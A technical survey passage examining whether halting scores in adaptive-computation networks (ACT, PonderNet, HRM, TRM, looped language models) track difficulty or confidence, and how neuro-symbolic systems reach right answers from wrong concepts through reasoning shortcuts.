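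In a second data set, CEXP, half of the pairs also differ by a few added edges, which a standard network can detect. Suppose a score is +1 for the satisfiable formulas in these pairs, −1 for the unsatisfiable ones, and 0 for both formulas in all other pairs. A classifier using this score can be right 75% of the time. A random satisfiable formula scores higher than a random unsatisfiable one with probability 0.75 and ties with it with probability 0.25, so the AUC is 0.875. The score does not separate the two formulas in half of the pairs, and in the other half it may reflect only the extra edges, so the AUC alone could overstate how well the score tracks satisfiability.

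A proof that some pair of formulas must get the same score refutes the claim that the score tracks satisfiability in general. The score could still track satisfiability on random formulas, where colour refinement can usually tell the formulas apart. But being able to tell them apart isn't evidence that the score tracks satisfiability, since a network would also need to separate formulas to use a shortcut.

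A limit is more useful for ordinary data when it divides the test cases into those the intended method could solve and those it couldn't. For the two-layer transformer, an experimenter could compare connected pairs more than nine edges apart with unconnected pairs. The algorithmic channel gives both groups a score of zero. If the network's scores still separate them, it must be because of degrees or some other global property of the graph. The overall AUC would hide this, because most connected pairs in a random graph are close together.

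## Halting scores read as difficulty or confidence

The two-layer transformers in the previous section failed on long paths because they always run the same number of layers. Other networks can repeat a step many times, and after each repetition they compute a halting score that determines whether they stop. People have taken a late stop as a sign that the problem is difficult, and an early stop as a sign that the network is confident in its answer. Whether either reading holds depends largely on whether the score had its own training target.

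### A price on time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced ACT, the method that most later work builds on. A recurrent network uses the same parameters at every step. After step n, it has a tentative output yₙ and a halting score hₙ between 0 and 1. It stops at the first step N where the scores add up to at least 0.99. The final output is an average of the tentative outputs, each weighted by its halting score, except that the last one's weight is the remainder R, which brings the total to 1. With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

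No label tells the network when to stop. The halting scores are shaped only by the loss L on the final output and by a penalty on time:

total loss = L + τ(N + R)

The designer chooses τ. Since N changes in jumps, Graves treats it as a constant. For a single input, the gradient for a halting score before the last step is then

∂L/∂y · (yₙ − y_N) − τ

The −τ term always pushes the score up, towards an earlier stop. The other term pushes it down if shifting weight from the last output to yₙ would raise the loss. The score therefore reflects whether the last answer is better than the current one by enough to outweigh the time penalty. On a problem that the network can't solve at all, more steps bring no improvement, so only the penalty remains and training pushes the network to stop at once.

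Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the weighted average with a real decision. Their halting score λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

If Lₙ is the loss of the answer at step n, the training loss is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + β · KL(p, prior)

The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. A chance of 0.1, for example, gives an average of 10 steps. Differentiating the rest of the loss shows what the score responds to:

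gradient for λₙ = (probability of reaching step n) × (Lₙ − Vₙ)

Here Vₙ is the expected loss if the network continues past step n. The score goes up if the current answer's loss is lower than Vₙ, and down if it is higher. Three made-up problems illustrate this for the first step.

| Problem | Loss at steps 1 to 4 | Push on the first halting score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | None |
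| Solvable in three steps | 0.69, 0.69, 0.05, 0.05 | Down, so the network continues |
| Beyond the network's ability | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | None |

Training pushes the halting score the same way on an easy problem and an impossible one, so the prior determines when the network stops in either case. In both methods, the number of steps can at best measure how long further computation keeps improving the answer. This matches difficulty only as long as the network can solve the problems it is given.

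### Do harder problems take more steps?

Graves tested ACT on parity, where the network is given 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Without ACT, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the extra steps brought the average error below 5%.

PonderNet's results on parity are the best early evidence for the difficulty reading. The network settled on about 3 steps even though the prior averaged 10, so it didn't simply copy the prior. Banino and colleagues then trained it on 96-entry vectors with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested it on vectors with 49 to 96. It was almost always right and used about 5 steps. They describe the increase from 3 to 5 as adapting to the task's complexity.

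However, the 3 and the 5 come from networks trained on vectors of different lengths. Even within one network, a score that only counted nonzero entries would rise on the larger problems, just as the obstacle-counting score fell on dense grids. A better test would compare problems of equal size that differ in difficulty.

Graves also found that networks with a low time penalty could solve parity equally well with very different numbers of steps. The problems were the same, so the differences must come from the methods the networks had learned. On Wikipedia text, a network with ACT spent more steps at spaces and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. But ACT did not improve its predictions much, so the extra steps may have tracked uncertainty without reducing it much. More steps can also do harm, and *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) gives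 an example that a network with ACT got wrong but would have got right after a single step.

A footnote in Graves's paper shows how misleading an individual halting score can be. When the penalty applied to the expected number of steps instead of the total, networks learned to set the first score just below the stopping threshold and keep the following scores at zero until the final step. With a first score of 0.98, eight zeros and then 0.9, the network runs for ten steps but is penalised for only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.16. The networks made the last outputs so large that they dominated the average despite their tiny weight. Reading the 0.98 as near certainty that it was time to stop would be wrong by nine steps.

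Two studies from 2026 found that the step count can stop varying altogether. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a loop to a language model so that it could run three of its middle layers repeatedly. They trained halting scores with the ACT and PonderNet objectives and tested them on 2,400 mathematics questions. Both versions stopped after one loop on every question and got 50.0% right, while always using two loops gave 54.7%. With a required minimum of two loops, neither version ran a third, so in both settings the step count could not be used to tell which questions were hard.

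*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet-style halting on binary addition depended on the order of the training data and often collapsed to an almost fixed number of steps. It also reports that steps with a high stopping probability get more weight in training. This could produce a feedback loop, in which a step that happens to have a high stopping probability early on gets more training, gives better answers and so gets an even higher stopping probability.

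### A score trained on correctness

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are small networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly revising a complete answer. Their halting scores have explicit targets, which Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, set out side by side. After each step, HRM computes one value for halting and one for continuing. Their targets are

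halt target = 1 if the whole current answer is correct, otherwise 0

continue target = the larger of the two values at the next step

HRM stops when the halt value exceeds the continue value. TRM has only the halt value, trained with cross-entropy on the same target, and stops when that value exceeds 0.5.

This is the loss from the first section, with the correctness of the current answer as the label. As with NeuroSAT's weak "unsat" answers, the loss is lowest when the probability matches the actual frequency, which here is the share of correct answers among states the halting layer can't distinguish. Its sign, zero and scale are fixed because no later classifier can compensate if training flips or stretches the score. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of being correct.

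"Confidence" therefore describes the training target. When high scores go with correct answers, this shows that training worked, just as high accuracy does for the main output. It does not show that a meaning emerged without supervision, which is what Oruganti proposed for Φ. Whether the score stays accurate on new puzzles and which features of the network's state it relies on remain open questions.

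The continue value complicates this reading for HRM. Suppose the halt and continue values are both perfectly accurate. If a puzzle is solved and will stay solved, halting and continuing both lead to a correct answer, so both values are 1. If the puzzle is hopeless, both are 0. HRM's rule compares the two values, and their difference is zero in both cases, although the halt value alone distinguishes them.

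### Fast answers to Sudoku

*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) studied TRM on Sudoku puzzles with 17 given digits, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. Dillon gave each of three trained networks four rotations of every puzzle and used the answer from whichever of the 12 runs halted first. That answer was correct on 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 91.5% for averaging the predictions of all 12.

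At least one run halted at the first step on 86.3% of puzzles, and the chosen answer was right on 99.2% of these. Accuracy was 78% on puzzles that took eight or more steps. The figures imply that accuracy was about 85% on all the puzzles where no run halted at the first step, and that puzzles with a first-step halt account for about a quarter of the errors.

TRM stops when its predicted chance of being correct passes 50%, so an early halt is an early confident prediction by design. The difference in accuracy is more informative, because the rule doesn't guarantee that the fastest answers will be the most reliable. A perfectly calibrated score could cross the threshold at 51% on the first step as easily as on the tenth. The 86.3% figure is also for the fastest of 12 runs. A single network halted after 4.4 steps on average at the end of the training run that Dillon tracked.

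| Training updates | Puzzles solved | Average halting step | Correlation of the halting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.2% | 15.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,500 | 19.3% | 13.9 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 30.8% | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| 4,500 | 73.5% | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| 6,500 | 84.7% | 4.4 | 1.00 |

Dillon describes the last column as a correlation with "actual convergence", which could mean that the answer is correct or that it has stopped changing. The training target suggests correctness. If so, the network could recognise its own correct answers long before it could solve most puzzles, which would be plausible because checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving one. If convergence means only that the answer has stopped changing, a network that settled on a wrong answer and halted would count as a success.

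Dillon also argues that the halting step measures difficulty. It correlates with the number of steps a conventional backtracking solver needs, at 0.61 for ordinary TRM and 0.73 for a version trained with four competing starting states. All the puzzles have 17 given digits, so the number of given digits can't explain the correlation, but other simple features might. Puzzles the network solved had an average of 12.3 empty cells with only one possible digit, compared with 3.1 for those it failed to solve however the digits were relabelled. Comparing puzzles with the same number of such cells would show whether the halting step tracks anything beyond that number.

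Relabelling provides a stronger objection. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, yet 89% of the puzzles that ordinary TRM failed on were solved under at least one of eight relabellings. The halting score mostly stayed below 0.5 in failed runs, and fewer than 5% of them halted before step 8. The network can therefore keep running on one version of a puzzle and solve another version of it, so the halting step reflects the particular run at least as much as the puzzle. Comparing how much the halting step varies across relabellings with how much it varies across puzzles would quantify this.

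### A settled answer can be wrong

HRM carries a state z from one step to the next. A fixed point is a state that the next step leaves unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x)

HRM's designers assumed that the network would reach a fixed point when it found the solution and then stay there. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and found that the network can settle on a wrong answer, or reach the correct one without settling.

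| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **State has settled** | The network has found the solution and keeps it | The network is stuck at a false fixed point |
| **State is still changing** | Later steps may spoil the solution | The network is wandering or still searching |

On hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed level for many steps and then dropped to zero almost at once, much like the sudden switch in NeuroSAT's votes. In some failed runs the state never settled, and in others it converged to a fixed point with a wrong answer.

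Ren and Liu mapped one puzzle that had a true and a false fixed point. The network found the solution within one or two steps when they started it closer to the true one, but stayed at the false one for many steps or for good when they started it closer to that. They counted conflicts by adding one for every surplus copy of a digit in a row, column or box. The false fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. On a straight line from there to the true fixed point, conflicts rose slightly and then fell to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would have stayed stuck. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

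The opposite mismatch appeared on very easy puzzles. Given a completed grid with one row or even one cell removed, HRM often found the right answer and then changed it, keeping its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. The training data contained only hard puzzles, so the network had little training in leaving an almost finished grid alone. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data stopped the network from changing correct answers and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

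HRM computes its halting score directly from the state, so once the state stops changing, the score does too. At a false fixed point, the network either halts with a wrong answer or runs until it reaches the step limit. Training discourages halting there, because the target for a wrong answer is 0 however stable the answer is. But the halting layer can learn to give settled wrong answers a low score only if it sees them in training. If most wrong answers in training come from states that are still changing, "settled" and "correct" nearly coincide in the training data, and a score for either would have almost the same loss. So an explicit target fixes the score's meaning only for the kinds of state that appear in training.

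Most of Dillon's failed runs didn't halt early, which suggests that TRM's score distinguishes the two to some extent. Evidence from HRM is less direct. Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy to 96.9% by adding the easier training puzzles, running several saved versions of the network on several relabellings of each puzzle, and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted. The vote could work even if many runs halted at false fixed points, because correct runs all give the same answer while wrong ones can disagree.

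An experimenter could test what a halting score tracks by comparing scores for states from all four cells of the table above. A score that tracks correctness should be low at false fixed points and high for correct answers that later steps will change. A score that tracks whether the state has settled should do the reverse. Sudoku suits this test because a short program can check the rows, columns, boxes and given digits, so the experimenter would know whether each state's answer is correct.

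### Moving the threshold

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, noticed that HRM's released code uses the halting score in training but almost always ignores it in testing, where the network runs for the maximum number of steps. They changed the code so that the network could also stop early in testing, and varied the threshold for stopping. One version stopped when the halt value was high enough, and the other when the difference between the halt and continue values was.

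Raising the threshold can only make the network stop later, so at the highest threshold it runs every step. Lower thresholds reduce computation, but Ge and colleagues conclude that halting did not improve accuracy and that running every step gave the best results.

This may seem to count against the halting score, but on Sudoku it is what we should expect even from a perfect one. Compared with the full run, stopping early changes accuracy by

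(share stopped while right that would have become wrong) − (share stopped while wrong that would have become right)

Ren and Liu found that once HRM had solved a hard Sudoku from the test set, later steps did not change the answer. If the puzzles in the threshold experiment behaved the same way, the share of puzzles solved and then lost is zero, and no stopping rule could beat the full run. A perfect halting score would match the full run's accuracy, and any drop below that at a given threshold would measure how often the score indicated confidence too soon.

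Mazes would make a better test. On a set of 30×30 mazes, where HRM was right 74.5% of the time, Ren and Liu found that most failures came from instability, with the network finding the correct path and then drifting away from it at the end of its run. A halting score that tracked correctness could prevent some of these failures by stopping the run earlier. If the score mainly tracked whether the state had settled, it would tend to miss these cases, because the state keeps changing after the network finds the path.

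Ge and colleagues also observed that HRM sometimes solves difficult Sudokus in only a few steps. This fits Ren and Liu's finding that the starting point can matter more than steady progress, and is another reason not to treat step count as a measure of difficulty.

### Knowing the answer in a language model

Reasoning language models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and often continue well after they could have given the right answer. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) studies how to detect when a model has reasoned enough to stop, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One obvious measure is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer, where a token is a word, a number or a fragment of one.

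They found that this probability often became high before the model had done any reasoning. A model can predict how an answer will begin from its usual format without being able to predict the rest. If most answers in a set start with the digit 1, for example, a high probability for "1" is very weak evidence that the model has found the answer. On easy problems, in 93% to 100% of the cases where the probability was high, neither the correct answer nor the model's eventual answer had yet appeared in the text.

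That alone doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer, since it could have worked out an easy problem without writing anything down. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore used a stricter check, in which they cut off the reasoning, made the model answer immediately and graded the complete answer. On harder problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, the forced answer was right 86% of the time at the point where the first-token measure levelled off, compared with 16% with no reasoning. The measure mostly reflected real progress on these problems but was unreliable on easy ones, and the forced-answer check shows which case applies.

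They also rejected a signal that looked much better. The difference between activations from correct and incorrect answers gave an AUC of 0.955, but the AUC was already that high at layer 0, before the network had computed anything. The signal must have come from the text, perhaps from features that mark some problems as easier. A second signal compared points before and after the first-token probability rose for good within the same chain of thought. Its AUC rose from 0.573 at layer 0 to 0.758 at layer 18, as we would expect of a signal that develops during reasoning.

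Adding this second signal to the activations at layer 18 made the model stop sooner, and subtracting it made the model continue. But a setting that shortened the reasoning by 31% also reduced accuracy from 72% to about 56%. The signal can make the model stop before it has the answer, so Jayabahu and Adeleke use the forced-answer check to decide where stopping is safe.

### Still changing, or about to go wrong

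Wang and colleagues trained a halting score on a different target from HRM's. After each loop, the label is "continue" if any deeper loop would lower the loss by more than a set margin, and "stop" otherwise. With a minimum of two loops, the model reached 56.9% accuracy using 2.04 loops on average. It answered 53 more of the 2,400 questions correctly than it did with exactly two loops every time. Without the minimum, this score also mostly stopped the model after one loop. A question the model can't solve at any depth should get the same "stop" label as one it has already solved, so "stop" doesn't indicate confidence.

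More computation can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) modified a 27-billion-parameter language model so it could make one to four passes before producing each token. On 198 difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 55.1% with one pass per token to 42.9% with four. With four passes, the model got 36 of the 109 questions it had answered correctly with one pass wrong, and got only 12 of the other 89 right.

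Aviss found that the size of the latest change in the state did not predict whether the next pass would help or do harm, so the natural rule of stopping when the state no longer changes much is unreliable. A probe that read the whole state could detect whether the computation was still unsettled, but this did not solve the problem either, because an unsettled computation was sometimes safe to continue. On 53 of the questions, the model wrote four different texts at the four depths and was right every time. On others, the computation was also unsettled, but one more pass would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

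Aviss therefore trained a probe to predict that second case directly. It reads the state at the first generated token, before the model has written the rest of its answer. Using the probe to choose the number of passes raised accuracy from 51.0% to 59.1%, close to the 61.1% that perfect choices would have given. (The 51.0% is lower than the earlier 55.1% because the two experiments grouped the questions differently for processing, which can change the generated text.)

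The 59.1% comes from the same questions that the probe was trained on, and on those it caught every vulnerable case. When Aviss left out each of the 48 vulnerable questions in turn and trained on the rest, the probe caught 29 of them, or 60%. Flagging questions at random at the same rate would have caught 37%. Aviss tried eight layers and chose one partly by its result on this test, but the difference would still be statistically significant after a correction for eight attempts. The state at the first token therefore seems to contain some information about whether more computation will spoil the answer, though the probe would still miss about two in five vulnerable cases among new questions.

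## Neuro-symbolic systems that give right answers from wrong concepts

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an image into symbols, such as the digits it shows, and a set of logical rules turns those symbols into an answer. Training usually provides labels only for the answer, so the symbols, often called concepts, are supervised only indirectly, like the scores in DSP and NeuroSAT. Fixed rules constrain the concepts much more than a learned classifier would, but a system can still give correct answers from the wrong concepts.

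### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose each input is a pair of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* that a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right.

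| True digits | Label | Swapped reading | XOR of the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers all possible pairs, so more data can't help. Flipping a signal's sign required a matching change in a learned classifier's weights. Here the rule stays the same, because XOR gives the same result for the swapped bits as for the originals.

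The gradient shows how a network ends up with one reading or the other. Let a and b be the probabilities that it reads the first and second image as 1. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, adds up the probabilities of all readings that lead to a given answer. The probability of the answer 1 is then

p = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

and its slope with respect to a is 1 − 2b. If the label is 1 and b is 0.6, the slope is negative and training pushes a down. If b is 0.4, training pushes a up. The label only drives the two readings apart, so small differences in the random starting weights can decide which digit the network calls 1.

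### Addition with some sums missing

Addition seems to pin down digits better than XOR does, but this depends on which sums appear in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained systems on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. They used four sums of even digits and four of odd ones. The even ones were

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12

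Suppose the network reads each image separately. Once we choose its reading of 4, the sums determine the other readings. If it reads 4 as 5, for example, it must read 6 as 5 and 8 as 7, and therefore 0 as 1 and 2 as 3. Only six choices for 4 keep every reading between 0 and 9.

| Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
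| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The sums of odd digits (1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12) can also be satisfied in six ways. No sum mixes even and odd digits, so 6 × 6 = 36 mappings fit all the labels, and 35 of them are wrong. The paper gives 7 × 7 = 49, but the printed sums allow only 36.

Every wrong mapping in the table gets all five digits wrong, so a network that learns one can have perfect answers and a concept accuracy of zero. The researchers found that, in the runs with the best answers, DeepProbLog used only three different digits. Two of the 36 mappings use only three digits, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7, and both get every digit wrong.

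### Counting the mappings

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. A shortcut is already an optimum of the training objective, so better optimisation can't remove it.

To count shortcuts, let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports and β the rule that computes the answer. A mapping α fits the data if

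β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended mapping from images to concepts always gives the right answers, and any other mapping that does so is a shortcut. Counting shortcuts this way assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine a single answer. It also includes only mappings that give each image one definite set of concepts. In systems that use probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, any weighted mixture of two optimal mappings is also optimal, so a task with even one shortcut has infinitely many, although some systems can't represent all the mixtures.

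*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a simple formula for the number of concept mappings that produce right answers when a network reads all the images together and training includes every combination of concepts. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that answer. The total is the product of these counts over all the answers.

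- For the XOR of two bits, two combinations lead to each answer, so the total is 2² × 2² = 16.
- For three bits, it is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.
- For the sum of two digits, it is more than 10⁷⁸, even with all 100 pairs in the training data.

The last number is so large because a network that processes both images together only needs to identify their total, and can then output any pair of digits with that total. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that outputs 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10.

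The number of shortcuts depends on how the network is restricted, so a published count means little without the class of mappings it covers. Bortolotti and colleagues built a program, countrss, that translates the condition on α into a logical formula and counts its solutions. For the XOR of three bits, it found 24 mappings instead of 65,536. We get the same number if each reported bit can depend on only one true bit, because there are six ways to order the bits and four ways to flip an even number of them. With a single training example, the count rose to 192.

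### Four remedies

Reading each image separately with the same network can prevent shortcuts on some tasks. With three bits, the input 0, 0, 0 has the label 0. If the network read 0 as 1, the rule would return 1, so swapping the bits no longer fits the labels. With all possible digit pairs, the sum of a digit with itself determines how the network must read that digit. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on these two tasks until they had 30 nearly optimal runs of each. Between 82.9% and 100% of the runs resulted in a shortcut when the networks read the images together, and none did when they read them separately. But the two-bit swap still fits the labels when the images are read separately, as do all 36 mappings for the restricted sums. The remedy is also harder to apply to photographs of crowded scenes, where objects overlap.

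Reconstruction requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts and some information about style. It can't do this if it reports the same digit for a 2 and a 4, so only one-to-one mappings remain. For the XOR of three bits, this reduces the number of mappings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. For the restricted sums, only two of the 36 mappings remain. One is correct, and the other reads each even digit as odd and each odd digit as even.

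Labels for some concepts can rule out the remaining wrong readings. In the restricted sums, labels for images of 4 and 9 should be enough, because each fixes a row of possible readings. Other tasks need many more. For the XOR of three bits, a network that reads the bits together needs labels for all eight combinations, or six if it must also reconstruct the input.

These results are for the restricted sums, all with separate reading. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks use the rules as a penalty during training. "Even use" is a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. Each cell gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, first for the answers and then for the concepts. A perfect score is 100.

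| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Even use | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Even use and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

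In theory, the labels for 4 and 9 rule out every shortcut, but on their own they did almost nothing for two of the systems. The count of shortcuts covers only the optima, and gradient descent can settle elsewhere. Combining the labels with even use of the digits may work because even use discourages mappings that use only three digits, while the labels decide between the two one-to-one mappings. Semantic Loss benefited least, probably because this version had an extra layer that predicts the answer and can compensate for wrong concepts.

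The fourth remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. Suppose a network is trained on the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. It can get all three right while mapping 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. If it must also predict the products, this mapping fails, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1 = 1. The products alone don't determine what 2 maps to, because 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. In the experiments, concept scores were 0.0 for all three systems with sums alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone, and at least 98.3 with both. This is the clearest success among the remedies, but it depends on finding a second task that rules out the wrong mappings the first one allows.

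### Driving scenes and other benchmarks

In a driving task, the rules may require a car to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops the car at the right times. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights in an emergency.

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts. The system scored 71.4 for its answers but only 39.4 for its concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the answer score to 68.2, so a developer comparing only answer scores would have chosen the version with worse concepts.

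Bortolotti and colleagues compared five systems on three tasks from their benchmark suite, rsbench. The tasks use restricted sums of digits, patterns of coloured shapes, and computer-generated traffic scenes. As before, cells with two numbers give the scores for answers and concepts. The last column gives the answer score in traffic scenes with the ambulance rule.

| System | Sums | Shapes | Traffic | Traffic, new rule |
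|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

The concept bottleneck model received labels for a few concepts and learned a linear layer to predict the answer from them. The last two systems have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from their activations after training, and this extraction can add noise.

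DeepProbLog's scores on the sums, 94 for answers and 6 for concepts, are the clearest sign of a shortcut. When both scores are low, such as 57 for answers and 7 for concepts, the result is harder to interpret because the system may not have learned the task. Concept scores also didn't predict which systems would do well with the new traffic rule. The network using CLIP, a large pretrained image model, had the lowest concept score in traffic scenes but the best result with the new rule. The concepts extracted from it may poorly reflect the information it uses.

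The number of concept labels needed also varies between concepts. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a perception network on computer-generated scenes with concept labels for 1% of the images. The network identified the size of objects with 88% accuracy but their colour with only 22%, so checking size alone would have given far too optimistic a view of the other concepts. With labels for 25% of the images, accuracy for colour rose to 82%.

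### When the rules determine the concepts

Researchers can check a task for shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the concept assigned to each class of image as an unknown and the rules as constraints. The concepts are identifiable if exactly one mapping from image classes to concepts satisfies the constraints.

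Their first example has four classes of image, for the digits 0 to 3. The only constraints are that the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do those of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both. Fixing the reading of 1 leaves two of them, because the readings of 0 and 3 can still trade places. (The paper says four remain.)

One test for shortcuts is to take a valid mapping, swap two concept values and check whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if even one swap passes, the concepts can't be identifiable, but also that the test can miss shortcuts. Suppose the constraints only require each reading to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, but no single swap turns one into another.

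Finding a second valid mapping proves that the concepts are not identifiable. Proving that no second mapping exists can be much harder. Takemura and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. Their program uses a logic solver to search for alternative mappings and adds constraints until only the intended one is left.

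Their analysis requires the rules to be known. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues studied models that learn the rules and the concepts together. According to Takemura and colleagues' summary of the result, ruling out every shortcut that assigns definite concepts also rules out all other shortcuts and makes the concepts identifiable.

Methods for analysing shortcuts can give misleading results. Takemura and colleagues group shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling, using the same relabelling for every concept. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, notes that this makes little sense when one concept is a colour and another a shape. On a benchmark with such concepts, padding the lists of values to equal length made 90.91% of pairs of solutions look unrelated, compared with 0% when each concept had its own relabelling. The padded version also depended on the order of the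 concepts in a configuration file.

Xu also looked at which shortcuts appear in trained networks. In 40,000 tests on arithmetic with digit images, networks misread a digit but still got the right answer because of the rule 94 times. In all 94 cases the product was zero, so reading one digit as 0 made the other irrelevant. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all such cases involved 7 instead. Random misreadings at the networks' usual error rates would have produced about 6.2 such cases per training run, and Xu observed 9.4. So the rule explains where these errors go unnoticed, but most of them may be ordinary mistakes.

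If the labels allow several mappings, a network's output could at least show uncertainty among them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists several methods for this, including an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. A single network that treats the concepts as independent often can't represent the right uncertainty. For example, if the images show 0 and 1, their XOR is 1, which allows the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the network gives each bit a probability of one half, then (0, 0) and (1, 1) also get a probability of one quarter each, and the answer is right only half the time.

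*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) argues that the overconfident choices reported earlier came from a loss that used only examples satisfying the constraint, not from independence. In its experiment, at most one of two lights could be on, and a separate network read each light. Training on violations as well prevented the overconfidence. But the only possible violation is both lights being on, so the labels already determine both readings. The experiment shows that the choice of loss matters, but it doesn't cover tasks like XOR, where several readings fit all the labels.

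### SATNet and the leaked digits

In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet, a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It looks for an assignment that satisfies as many learned clauses as possible, using the same vector technique that Mojžíšek and colleagues connect with NeuroSAT. Its most striking result was on visual Sudoku, where the input was 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each empty cell, and the output was the completed grid. An image network read the digits, and SATNet filled in the empty cells.

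After training on 9,000 puzzles, the system solved 63.2% of 1,000 new ones, which was close to what its designers considered the theoretical limit. A good digit reader is right on 99.2% of images, and a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average, so the chance of reading them all correctly is about 0.992^36.2 = 74.8%. The designers described the training as minimally supervised, and the paper won an honourable mention for best paper at a leading conference. The network seemed to have learned to read digits and play Sudoku from completed grids alone.

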